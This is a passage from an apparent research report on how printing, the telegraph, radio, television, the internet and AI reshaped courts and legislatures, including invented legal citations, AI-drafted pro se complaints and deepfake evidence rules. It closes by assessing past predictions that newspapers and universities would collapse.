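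British Columbia went further and moved whole categories of dispute online. Its Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 for disputes between owners in shared buildings, and began taking most small claims up to C$5,000 a year later. People first fill in an online questionnaire that explains the law and suggests ways to settle. The parties then negotiate, with a case manager's help if they need it. If that fails, a tribunal member decides, usually from written arguments, and the winner can enforce the decision like a court order. The tribunal used ordinary technology and mattered because a government gave it legal powers, as with the Open University's degrees.

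The pandemic forced a much larger change in 2020. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported that Texas courts, which had never held a civil hearing by video, held 1.1 million remote proceedings between March 2020 and February 2021. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the share of tenants who missed their eviction hearings fell from nearly 40% in 2019 to about 13% in early 2021. Emergency limits on evictions had also changed which cases reached court, so remote access can't account for the whole drop. The National Center for State Courts found that remote hearings in Texas took about a third longer than hearings in person.

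Older studies suggest that video hearings can change outcomes. Diamond and colleagues (2010) found that average bail in Cook County, Illinois, rose by 51% in the affected types of case after judges began seeing defendants on a screen in 1999. Ingrid Eagly (2015) found that detained immigrants were more likely to be deported after video hearings, mainly because fewer of them hired lawyers or applied to stay. Among those who did apply, judges decided video and in-person cases about the same way. The Cook County result is a poor guide to modern video calls because the 1999 picture was faint and black-and-white. Eagly's finding concerns how people behave when they feel cut off from a hearing, which a sharper picture may not change.

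Many courts kept video for short, routine matters and went back to the courtroom for trials. Federal rule-makers have recommended a change that would let courts compel more witnesses to testify remotely (Law360, *How Rule 45 Update May Change Remote Trial Subpoenas*).

### Social media, evidence and juries

Courts had to decide what counted as proof of who wrote a social media post. In 2011 Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial for a man convicted of murder because prosecutors had used a MySpace page said to be his girlfriend's to show that she had threatened a witness. The page had her photograph and date of birth, but anyone could have put them there. Courts in other states accepted weaker proof and let juries decide who had written the posts. Both groups of courts applied the existing rule that a party must show a document is what it appears to be.

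Phones created a newer problem by letting jurors research a case or discuss it with strangers from inside the courthouse. Michigan adopted a rule against this in 2009, and a few months later federal judges received model instructions that named Facebook and YouTube. In 2011 Arkansas's supreme court overturned a death sentence partly because a juror had kept tweeting after the judge told him to stop. When the Federal Judicial Center surveyed 508 federal judges that year, only 30 had caught a juror using social media. Judges rarely see what jurors do at home, so the practice was probably more common than the survey found.

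### Invented citations

In June 2023, within seven months of ChatGPT's release, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in Mata v. Avianca whose brief cited cases the chatbot had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists similar decisions from around the world. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

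The number of new cases involving invented citations may have peaked. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He credits better models for the decline and doesn't think invented citations are a major problem. The decline is recent. In OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), he was still describing a rising rate in April. The database includes only errors that a judge noticed and wrote about, and judges may stop writing about a familiar mistake.

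Fines may have helped. OPB reports that a lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record. But *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. It also describes AI-written arguments that subtly hurt the client. Checking whether a cited case exists doesn't catch those, so better models could reduce the number of decisions faster than they reduce the harm.

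### More people suing without a lawyer

People who represent themselves (pro se litigants), excluding prisoners, filed about 23,000 federal civil suits a year between 2005 and 2022. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that the number reached 41,490 in fiscal year 2025, and that the pro se share of cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports a later count of 29,323 for 2026 by May, more than in all of 2023.

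The pattern fits AI well as an explanation. The rise came mostly in types of case where people already often sued without lawyers, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and hardly at all in fields such as patents. Filings passed their pre-ChatGPT peak in all but six states. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that a nearly flat trend began rising by about three percentage points a year when ChatGPT appeared, with no sudden jump. People learning gradually about a new tool would produce that kind of curve.

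Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Filings were already recovering from the pandemic in 2021, household debt was growing, and in 2025 the federal government stopped bringing many of the consumer and civil rights cases it used to bring for people. The debt explanation is weak. People who fall behind on payments usually get sued, so growing debt should have produced more defendants, but Shah and Levy found that the number of pro se defendants fell slightly while the number of pro se plaintiffs nearly doubled. The drop in federal cases better explains part of the jump in 2025, though it can't explain the growth in 2024.

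Measuring AI use directly is difficult. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through a detector, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints written before ChatGPT. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same California complaints, depending on its settings. With a more careful method, the Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara County complaints they examined. The growth in AI use is believable, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

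Pro se litigants are filing more lawsuits but are not clearly succeeding more often. Pro se plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others. Georgetown Law, using Shah and Levy's figures, notes that pro se litigants as a group now lose slightly less often and settle slightly more. These findings are compatible because Cohen-Sasson compared two kinds of complaint in the same years, while Georgetown Law compared outcomes between years. People who rely on AI to write a whole complaint may also have had weaker cases to begin with.

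State courts hear more than 90% of American civil cases, but the evidence there is thinner. Their civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023 (Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*). Contract disputes drove the increase. Many of those are debt claims brought by companies with lawyers, so it is unknown how much AI contributed.

### Faked evidence and new rules

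Individual judges made rules about AI quickly. In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify that they had not used AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the result. In 2025 California told its courts to ban generative AI or adopt a policy on its use by staff and judges. In 2026 one state began requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Coverage is still patchy. Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* reports that North Carolina has no statewide rule and that only one of its trial court districts has issued an order.

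National rules of evidence have moved far more slowly. The federal evidence rules committee published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025. It would have applied the tests for expert testimony to machine output offered without an expert, such as a facial recognition match presented by someone who had only run the software. Many commenters thought the wording too broad, and some saw no problem to solve yet. In May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed for now (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*) and rewrote the draft so that it would ordinarily require an expert. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort.

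The committee has also drafted, but not approved, a rule on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Under the draft, a party who calls an item fake must first produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is fake. The other side must then show that the item is more likely real than not. The first step would prevent lawyers from challenging every genuine video without evidence.

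Deepfakes in court still seem to be rare. According to testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a search by the committee's legal adviser found no reported case about one. But reported cases leave out most of what happens in trial courts. In September 2025, a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a lawsuit after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. Courts would also have no record of deepfakes they failed to detect.

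*U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that more than 60% of federal judges have tried AI at least once, though this does not mean they rely on it. In 2025, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained errors and later explained that staff had drafted the rulings with AI.

### Whether courts can shut out volume

Courts can enforce a ban on cameras because bailiffs can see them. Nobody can reliably tell whether a person wrote a complaint with AI, and even if a court could tell, it would still have to hear the case. Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789, federal courts can't decline cases wholesale, and only Congress can add judges.

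So far the extra work is noticeable but manageable. Shah and Levy count about 18,000 more pro se suits in 2025 than in an average year before ChatGPT. That is about 27 more a year for each of the roughly 670 federal district judgeships, on top of some 450 civil suits. Pro se cases take more of a judge's time than their number suggests, because judges must read the filings generously and often have to explain procedure. Each case also has more docket entries than before. The average in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 to 23.3, and the total from pro se cases in each court was up 158% by the second quarter of 2025. Even so, cases took no longer to finish.

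Legislatures can reduce the number of lawsuits even if courts can't. In 1996 Congress made prisoners pay filing fees in instalments and ended the fee waiver for most prisoners who had already had three suits dismissed. The law professor Margo Schlanger found that by 2001 prisoners' federal civil suits had fallen by 43% from their peak, while the number of people behind bars had grown by 23%. She also concluded that the law made good claims harder to bring and win. A higher fee for everyone would probably work the same way, and would keep out many of the people AI has helped to reach a court.

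### Coding the six cases

The levels for printing describe England, and the others describe the United States.

| Technology | First commercial use | Level after 14 years | Level today | Direction | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | About 1450 | 0 (1464) | 2 | Strengthened | About 120 years |
| Telegraph | 1845 | 1 (1859) | 1 | Mixed | No level 2 change |
| Radio | 1920 | 1 (1934) | 2 | Mixed | 26 years |
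| Television | 1941 | 1 (1955) | 2 | Mixed | 15 years |
| Internet | 1989 | 2 (2003) | 2 | Strengthened | 7 years |
| Social media | 1997 | 2 (2011) | 2 | Mixed | 12 years |

The lag for printing ends in 1571, when Plowden's reports were published. Counting from 1476, when William Caxton set up the first press in England, would shorten the lag to 95 years. A coder who thinks binding precedent gave courts a large new share of power, and that this was mostly due to printing, could raise printing's level today to 3.

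Radio's lag ends with Rule 53 in 1946, but it would be shorter if a state court adopted Canon 35 before then. Television's first level would change most easily of any in the table, because Colorado acted just after the 14-year period ended. If another state had written the ABA's television wording into its rules by 1955, that level would be 2.

The lag for the internet ends with the Ohio filing test of 1996, and the lag for social media ends with Michigan's jury rule of 2009. The internet is still at 2 because judges who hear cases by video do the same job as before, and British Columbia's tribunal has no American counterpart with as wide a reach.

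American courts changed more than these levels suggest. Marc Galanter found that 11.5% of federal civil cases ended in a trial in 1962, but only 1.8% did in 2002. He and other scholars attribute the decline to the cost of lawsuits, the growth of arbitration and judges who encourage settlement, none of which began with a new way of sending information.

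## What happened to legislatures

A legislature can defend itself against a new technology more easily than a court can, because it writes the country's laws as well as its own rules. But its members have to win elections, so they can't ignore anything that changes what voters know or how voters reach them.

A technology could change a legislature's formal powers (such as making laws and approving taxes), its procedures (such as who may speak and who may watch), its members' behaviour, or the public's trust in them. The six technologies mostly changed procedures, behaviour and trust. None took away the British or American legislature's power to make laws or approve spending. The depth scale measures only powers and procedures, so a legislature could still score 1 even if most of its members became grandstanders whom few people trusted.

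### Printing and the secrecy of debates

The English Parliament long debated in secret, at first to protect its members from the king. Vice and Farrell describe in *The History of Hansard* how printing made this difficult. In 1641 the Commons ordered the public hangman to burn a speech that Lord Digby had printed. Parliament was also competing with the king for public support, and in the same year it let printers sell accounts of its proceedings. After the king's execution, members wanted secrecy again, this time from the public. In 1694 the Commons barred newsletter writers from reporting debates, and in 1738 it extended the ban to the months when Parliament was not sitting.

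Publishers kept changing format to get around the ban on reporting debates. From 1739 the *Gentleman's Magazine* printed debates from the "Senate of Magna Lilliputia", in which the prime minister, Robert Walpole, appeared as "Waleup". For three years Samuel Johnson wrote all these speeches from scanty notes, although he said he had been inside Parliament only once. The ban therefore made reports less accurate without stopping them. Walpole complained that writers had made him argue the opposite of what he meant.

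In 1771 the Commons tried to arrest two newspaper printers, who took refuge in the City of London. The City's magistrates insisted that only their own officers could make arrests there, and the Commons sent two of the magistrates to the Tower. The public sided with the newspapers. According to UK Parliament's *Official report*, Parliament never again tried to enforce the 1738 resolution against publishing its debates. Reporters got regular seats in the gallery in 1803, and the Commons took over publishing its debates in 1909.

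Printers had been working in England for almost 300 years by 1771, so printing alone can't explain why secrecy ended then. The radical MP John Wilkes had stirred up interest in Parliament during the 1760s, and newspapers could make money by satisfying it. That interest later faded. *The Times* stopped giving debates a full page in 1990, and UK Parliament notes that most other newspapers did the same within a few years.

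### Petitions and the time to debate them

People had petitioned Parliament since the Middle Ages, usually about private grievances. The sociologist David Zaret argued in *Origins of Democratic Culture* (2000) that printing turned petitions into public argument in the 1640s, because organisers could circulate a text to gather signatures and then sell copies to influence everyone else. According to the history project ECPPEC, Parliament responded in 1661 with an Act against Tumultuous Petitioning, which limited large petitions on political and religious subjects.

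National campaigns against slavery and for political reform later produced far more petitions than members could discuss. UK Parliament's *The history of petitions* gives an average of nearly 17,600 a year between 1837 and 1841. In April 1842 the Commons adopted a standing order, preserved in UK Parliament's archive of its rules, that barred debate on a petition when a member presented it. A companion order limited the member to saying who had sent the petition, how many had signed it, what it alleged and what it asked for.

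*Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture* (Huzzey and Miller, 2020) found that petitioning kept growing even as more people got the vote, with 165 million signatures recorded between 1833 and 1918, or nearly two million a year. The paper also argues that petition campaigns pioneered the kind of national organisation that political parties later adopted, and that disciplined parties strengthened the government at Parliament's expense. If so, printing may have contributed to Parliament's loss of power, but only through a long chain of other causes.

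### The telegraph and radio

The telegraph affected American voters more than Congress. Wang measured how far each county was from the nearest daily paper with a telegraph link to Washington. Cutting that distance by about 260 miles raised turnout in presidential elections by roughly 3.2 percentage points. Wang found little sign of any effect on the parties' vote shares, and none on how members of Congress voted or how many bills they introduced. But the data end in 1852, when members had had only a few years to adjust.

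Radio changed which voters were worth pleasing. Strömberg (1999), in *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, set out the reasoning in a model of two candidates who promise money to different counties. In simplified form:

votes gained = residents × share who hear the promise × share who vote × share whose vote it would change

Suppose a county has 1,000 adults, half of them vote, and a candidate's promise of money for the county would win over 10% of the voters who hear it. If 20% of voters hear it, the candidate gains 10 votes. If radio raises that share to 60%, the candidate gains 30 votes, so the county should get more money.

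Strömberg tested this on the Federal Emergency Relief Act, which distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935 and at its peak supported about 16% of Americans. Governors divided each state's money among its counties. Radio ownership ranged from 63% of households in New Jersey to 5% in Mississippi. Across about 3,000 counties, each additional percentage point of households with a radio was associated with 0.62% more relief spending. Most of the effect (0.55%) came directly from radio, which Strömberg attributes to listeners knowing more about what politicians promised and did. The other 0.07% came from higher turnout. A county with radio ownership one standard deviation above the average received about 11% more relief money.

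People with radios were richer, but that is unlikely to explain why counties with more radios received more relief, because richer counties received less when other things were equal. Strömberg also controlled for unemployment, education and race. The published article, *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (2004), reaches the same main conclusion. Counties with many radios may still have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how well their residents organised.

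This is evidence about elected politicians in general, since governors made the decisions. It suggests that a medium can redirect public money without changing any of the legislature's rules. Radio also let Franklin Roosevelt speak to the whole country from the White House, while more than 500 members of Congress competed for airtime.

### Television and turnout

Voter turnout in the United States fell sharply after 1960, although many people had expected television to bring Americans closer to politics. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used two interruptions in television's spread to estimate how much of the fall it had caused. The Second World War stopped station construction, and in 1948 federal regulators froze new licences for more than three years because signals were interfering with one another. Some places therefore got television years later than others, partly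 by accident. Signals from big cities also reached small rural counties nearby, so Gentzkow could compare similar counties that got television at different times.

Television reduced turnout in midterm elections by about 2% per decade after it arrived, enough to explain half of the fall in midterm turnout since the 1950s. The estimated effect in presidential years would explain about a quarter of the fall, but it is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

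Gentzkow attributes the fall in turnout to people switching to television from newspapers and radio, which carried more political news, especially about local races. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates for Congress. Midterm turnout also fell more where one city's stations served many congressional districts and so had less time for each.

Television's effect on turnout varied by country. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) used the gradual spread of signals across Norway in the 1960s and 1970s and found that public television could increase turnout. Programme content probably mattered more than the device. American radio, unlike American television, had raised turnout. Gentzkow suggests that people could listen to the radio while reading a newspaper, so they didn't have to choose between the two.

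These turnout results concern voters. Lower turnout may change whom members of Congress listen to, but it does not change Congress's powers or procedures.

### Cameras in the chamber

The House of Representatives began televising its debates in 1979 on C-SPAN, a nonprofit cable network, and the Senate followed in 1986. Al Gore, then a congressman from Tennessee, gave the first televised House speech and predicted that the good would far outweigh the bad. Others blame the cameras for much of what has gone wrong in Congress since.

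Newt Gingrich and other House Republicans soon discovered that they could attack Democrats in evening speeches to an almost empty chamber, since viewers at home saw only the person speaking. In May 1984, Speaker Tip O'Neill had the cameras pan across the empty seats. He could do this because the House operates the cameras and C-SPAN only carries the pictures.

The evidence that cameras changed the Senate is suggestive. Mixon, Gibson and Upadhyaya (2003), in *Has Legislative Television Changed Legislator Behavior?*, studied the years 1959 to 1998 and estimated that television increased the number of filibusters, in which senators block a vote by prolonging debate. But comparing one chamber before and after cameras arrived can't easily separate their effect from that of other changes over those four decades, such as the parties moving further apart.

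A narrower comparison gives somewhat better evidence. In *Observability and Reasoned Discourse*, Caspi and Stiglitz found that after cameras entered the Senate, senators' speeches grew more like those of their own party and less like those of the other. The Fulcrum's *TV coverage of the Senate may reduce its effectiveness* reports that they compared about 300,000 speeches from January 1983 to January 1989. It also reports that senators spent more time in "morning business", when they can talk about anything. Because the period is short, slow trends are less likely to explain the changes. However, control of the Senate changed hands in the election six months after the cameras went in, which could also have affected how senators spoke.

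In *The C-SPAN Effect*, Gennaro and Ash (2026) used 497,910 speeches from 1998 to 2014 to compare House members from the same state and year whose districts had C-SPAN on different channels. People looking for something to watch tended to start at the lowest channel and move up, so more of them came across C-SPAN where it had a low number. Cable companies had mostly assigned those numbers for technical and historical reasons.

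Where viewing was one standard deviation higher, members' language was between 0.16 and 0.37 standard deviations more emotive, depending on which other factors the estimate controlled for. The effect was concentrated in competitive districts, where members had most to gain from impressing voters. The speeches apparently won support, because incumbents with more viewers got better approval ratings and more votes. But those members did no more of the work that the study measured, such as appearing as witnesses before committees. By contrast, members whom newspapers covered more closely worked harder, but spoke no more emotively and did no better in elections.

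The raw correlation between viewing and emotive speech was close to zero, so the finding depends on channel numbers being unrelated to anything else that affects speeches. Two checks support that assumption. Districts where C-SPAN later had a low channel number had not produced noticeably more emotive speeches in the two decades before C-SPAN existed. The channel number of C-SPAN2, which shows the Senate, also had no significant effect on House members.

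Cameras appear to have changed what members say more than what legislatures do. *The Polarization Will Not Be Televised* (2024) covers 91 chambers of American state legislatures, which began broadcasting or streaming at different times between 1987 and 2022. After cameras arrived, the parties moved no further apart than in chambers without them, and members were no more loyal to their party. The share of bills that passed fell by about 2.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimates rule out large effects on these outcomes, but the estimate for late budgets is too imprecise to show whether cameras caused them.

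These findings are compatible. Members can perform for the cameras and bargain in private, and state legislators may have had too few viewers to make performing worthwhile. The state results are still the best reason to doubt that cameras caused the dysfunction in Congress.

### Email, electronic petitions and phones

Members of Congress received about 200 million messages in 2004, four times as many as in 1995, according to the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. Email accounted for all of the growth. The 2004 total was around 1,000 messages a day for each of the 535 members, yet a House member may employ only 18 permanent staff, a limit that dates from 1975.

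Offices coped by using software to group identical emails and send standard replies. Advocacy groups had made writing to Congress almost effortless, so each message was weaker evidence that the sender felt strongly. Staff told the foundation that a personal message counted for much more than a copied one. Email therefore greatly changed the work of an office but had hardly any effect on the passage of bills.

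The internet also partly reversed the British rule of 1842. Since 2015, a petition on Parliament's website gets a reply from the government at 10,000 signatures, and at 100,000 a committee considers it for debate. Petitioners get a hearing but have no power over the result. In 2019, more than six million people signed a petition to cancel Britain's departure from the European Union. MPs debated it, and the government refused. By contrast, when more than 1.25 million people signed the Chartists' petition for the vote for all men in 1839, the Commons voted not to consider it.

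The pandemic brought a larger change, as it did in the courts. From May 2020 the House of Representatives let absent members vote through a colleague and held committee hearings by video. A new Republican majority ended proxy voting in January 2023.

Social media weakened the House's control over video of its floor. In June 2016 Democrats occupied the floor to demand a vote on gun control, and the presiding officer declared a recess, which turned the official cameras off. Members streamed the protest from their phones, and C-SPAN broadcast the streams. The following January the House introduced fines of $500 for a first offence of filming on the floor and $2,500 for each later offence.

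### Mobile internet and trust in government

The best international evidence on trust comes from the spread of third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which gave many people their first fast internet connection. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined coverage maps with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, approval of government fell as coverage grew.

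The pattern across countries suggests that people were learning things their governments wanted to hide. Approval fell only where the internet was uncensored, and fell more where the government censored newspapers and television. News of real scandals, including the leaked Panama Papers on offshore wealth, made people in covered regions think their government was more corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, approval rose. Faster internet access probably damages a legislature's reputation most where there is misconduct to find.

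In Europe, Guriev and colleagues found that governing parties lost votes as coverage grew, and that among opposition parties only anti-establishment populists gained votes. This affected who sat in parliaments, but the survey questions were about government, so the findings are only indirect evidence of what happened to legislatures.

A wider review of the research also found that effects differed between countries. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues) examined 496 articles, published between 2001 and 2021 according to the Hertie School. Digital media use was associated with more political participation and better access to information, especially in autocracies and newer democracies. Declining trust and growing populism and polarisation were more evident in established democracies such as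 those of Europe and the United States, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How dangerous is digital media for democracy?*. One possible reason is that people with a censored press have more to gain from a new source of news. Many of the articles report only correlations, so the link with declining trust may arise because distrustful people spend more time online.

### Machine-written letters and bills

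Legislators had trouble recognising machine-written mail well before ChatGPT. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3 wrote the rest from the students' examples. The researchers reported for Brookings that response rates to the student and GPT-3 emails differed by only 2% overall and did not differ on three of the six issues.

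The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because current models write far better than GPT-3 did. It also measured replies, which don show whether an office takes the advice it receives. Legislators' offices could also use AI to answer constituents. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* reports on experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch in which personalised replies of this kind increased constituents' trust.

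People can flood officials with false opinions without using AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. AI can make every message different, which defeats the software that groups identical emails. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that a campaign against limits on gas appliances in southern California used an AI-powered service to send more than 20,000 comments. The regional air-quality board voted the rules down in June 2025, but business groups had also lobbied against them, so the comments may not have decided the vote. Both examples involve regulators, which have to invite public comment. Comparable evidence for legislatures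 is scarce.

Legislators have used AI to write laws since 2023. That year the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and its sponsor later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the United Arab Emirates planned to have AI draft and revise its laws, and that officials expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70%. In March 2024 the US House banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but in September 2025 it announced that it would give them access.

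Faster drafting would not make Congress pass many more laws. Members introduced more than 15,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, and fewer than 300 became law. Most of the others lacked support or floor time, which better drafting doesn't provide. The United Arab Emirates can expect a bigger gain because its rulers don't need a majority in an elected chamber.

A legislature can also refuse paperwork in a way that a court can't. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used a computer program to generate about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform he opposed. The Senate's president ruled most of them out of order, and the Senate passed the reform that October. Voters rejected it in a referendum the following year. Letters from the public are harder to refuse, because an office that ignores mail to avoid machine-written letters will also ignore some of its voters.

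### Coding the six cases

The levels for printing describe England, and the others describe the United States.

| Technology | First commercial use | Level after 14 years | Level today | Direction | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | About 1450 | 0 (1464) | 2 | Mixed | About 190 years |
| Telegraph | 1845 | 1 (1859) | 1 | Mixed | No level 2 change |
| Radio | 1920 | 1 (1934) | 1 | Mixed | No level 2 change |
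| Television | 1941 | 2 (1955) | 2 | Mixed | 11 years |
| Internet | 1989 | 2 (2003) | 2 | Mixed | 8 years |
| Social media | 1997 | 2 (2011) | 2 | Mixed | 11 years |

The lag for printing ends in 1641, when Parliament first approved printed reports of its proceedings. A coder who considers secrecy a large part of Parliament's power, or who blames printing for the growth of disciplined parties, could raise today's level to 3.

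Television's lag ends in 1952, when Speaker Sam Rayburn barred cameras from House committee hearings, because a ban counts as a change of rules, as it does for the courts. Rayburn restored the ban in 1955, after two years of Republican control. If only admitting cameras to the floor counted, the lag would be 38 years and the level for 1955 would be 1.

The first change for the internet came in 1997, when a House rule required committees to publish their documents electronically where feasible. The first change for social media came in 2008, when new rules let members of Congress post official material on outside sites such as YouTube. Both changes are modest, and a stricter coder would rate the internet at level 1 until the pandemic.

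Radio's level is the most debatable. The House let stations carry its debates in 1978, but it did so as part of its preparations for television, so the table credits that change to television. New Zealand's parliament began broadcasting its debates by radio in 1936, so radio would score 2 there, with a lag of about 16 years.

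## How past predictions of collapse and survival fared

People who predict how a technology will affect an institution have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In 1845 an editor expected the telegraph to put newspapers out of business, but it helped them. In 2005 one of the world's largest accounting firms expected American newspapers to earn more each year, shortly before their income fell by more than a third.

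Scoring a past prediction fairly requires a deadline, a checkable outcome, and a source from the time the prediction was made. Without a deadline, a prediction of collapse can't be proved wrong, because the collapse may still come. A vague outcome lets both sides claim they were right. Later sources are unreliable because people invent or improve quotations. For example, *The slow evolution of electronic publishing* (Odlyzko, 1997) quotes Bill Gates as saying in 1981 that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody. Gates has denied saying it, and nobody has produced a record of it from 1981.

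Predictions that meet these conditions are scored as right, wrong or pending. The rest cannot be scored, although history can still show whether their reasoning was sound. Collapse means level 4 on the depth scale. Survival is harder to define because an institution can keep its name and most of its organisations while losing its main source of income.

### Bennett and the telegraph

In May 1845, a year after Samuel Morse's line first connected Washington and Baltimore, *New York Herald* editor James Gordon Bennett wrote that newspapers which merely passed on news "must submit to destiny, and go out of existence". Readex's *Defying Destiny* attributes this prediction to the fear that news would arrive first at the telegraph office, where editors would have to queue for it with everyone else. Merchants would telegraph news to each other, and newspapers would lose their readers and then their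 advertisers.

Bennett made an exception for papers with their own ideas, including the *Herald*, which he expected to become more influential than ever. The *Alexandria Gazette* also predicted that the telegraph would supply the facts and leave newspapers to explain them.

The prediction can't be scored, because it has no deadline and almost any paper that survived could count as one of the exceptions. Its reasoning was wrong, though. A telegraph could carry a report to one office within minutes, but only a newspaper could then deliver it to thousands of people. Papers used the telegraph to print more news and less commentary, the reverse of what Bennett and the *Gazette* had expected. The federal census counted 2,526 newspapers and periodicals in 1850 and 4,051 in 1860.

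Bennett doesn't deserve credit for his prediction, because the cause he named had the opposite effect. Readex suggests that the internet has belatedly proved him right, but he gave no date, so any later decline would have made him look right.

### Lectures, textbooks and the university

Samuel Johnson thought that cheap books had made lectures unnecessary, except in subjects that need experiments. He pointed out that a listener whose attention lapses can't go back, as a reader can. The University of Pennsylvania's *Samuel Johnson on the lecture* reproduces these remarks from Boswell's biography.

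Johnson was describing how people ought to learn in his own time and did not say that universities would change, so his remark is not a failed prediction, even though universities still lecture. Boswell published the remark in 1791, seven years after Johnson died. Thomas Edison made a more specific claim. According to Odlyzko, he expected in 1913 that films would largely or entirely replace textbooks "in a few years", which is close enough to a deadline to score the prediction as wrong.

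The economist Eli Noam made a much more careful case against universities in *Electronics and the Dim Future of the University* (1995). He divided their work into creating, storing and passing on knowledge, and argued that computer networks were weakening the university's hold on all three. Researchers had become so specialised that their closest colleagues worked elsewhere. Libraries could no longer afford to own everything, since the price of a year of *Chemical Abstracts*, an index to chemistry research, had risen from $12 in 1940 to $17,400 by 1995. A lecture at a private university cost each student nearly $50 an hour, so an electronic rival could easily charge less.

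Noam was largely right about research and libraries. Scholars now routinely work with people they seldom meet, and read journals on their own computers. He was wrong about teaching, which brings in much of a university's income. He knew that students needed degrees to enter many professions, but called this requirement a "weak and mostly legal reed" for universities to lean on. He thought it would protect them only while they controlled accreditation and the public rejected other credentials. He imagined a "McGraw-Hill University", run by the textbook publisher.

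McGraw-Hill never opened a university. Kaplan, the test preparation company, built a large online one but transferred it to Purdue, a public university, in 2018. Noam's examples of the new competition included an all-electronic college linked to a cable television company. It became Jones International University, which won accreditation but later closed. Universities' control over credentials, which Noam considered weak protection, has lasted for 31 years.

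The article still cannot be scored as a forecast, because Noam gave no date, writing only that the threats would "surely arrive", and he attached several sensible caveats. He warned that people often expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. He thought that small tutorial colleges and hands-on training would suffer least, and he advised universities to put more effort into mentoring and community. The caveats have proved more accurate than the title, but they also make it hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

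### Half of American colleges

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, was known for his theory of disruptive innovation, in which a cheap product that starts out worse than its rivals improves until it takes their customers. He applied it to colleges in several forecasts with different deadlines. *Are More Colleges Closing?* (Muehlenbeck and Pineda, 2019) quotes a 2011 forecast that half of the country's 4,000 colleges and universities would be bankrupt in 10 to 15 years. *Christensen Scorecard* (Hill, 2019) transcribes a 2013 talk in which he said that "maybe half of the universities will be in bankruptcy" in 15 years. When he was asked in 2017 whether he still expected this within a decade, he said yes, and that he might bet on nine years rather than ten. The deadlines fall between 2026 and 2028.

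Newton, in *Ten Years In, We Are Still Nowhere Close To Massive College Closures*, checked the forecast against federal counts of degree-granting institutions.

| Type of institution | 2012–13 | 2019–20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 1,451 | 697 | −52% |
| Public | 1,623 | 1,625 | +0.1% |
| Private nonprofit | 1,652 | 1,660 | +0.5% |
| All | 4,726 | 3,982 | −16% |

These are net figures, so new colleges can mask closures. Even so, the number of for-profit colleges fell by half, though not for the reason Christensen gave. Muehlenbeck and Pineda, writing for an association of colleges, attribute the closures mainly to tighter regulation.

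Newton argues that Christensen had it backwards, because his 2011 book with Henry Eyring treated for-profit colleges as likely winners. Michael Horn, who worked with Christensen, had already rejected this reading in *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?* (2018). He said that they had never considered for-profits inherently disruptive, and that two of their favourite examples, Western Governors University and Southern New Hampshire University, were nonprofits. Southern New Hampshire's growth supports him. But Newton also quotes the book as saying that current trends favoured "online educators, particularly the for-profit ones".

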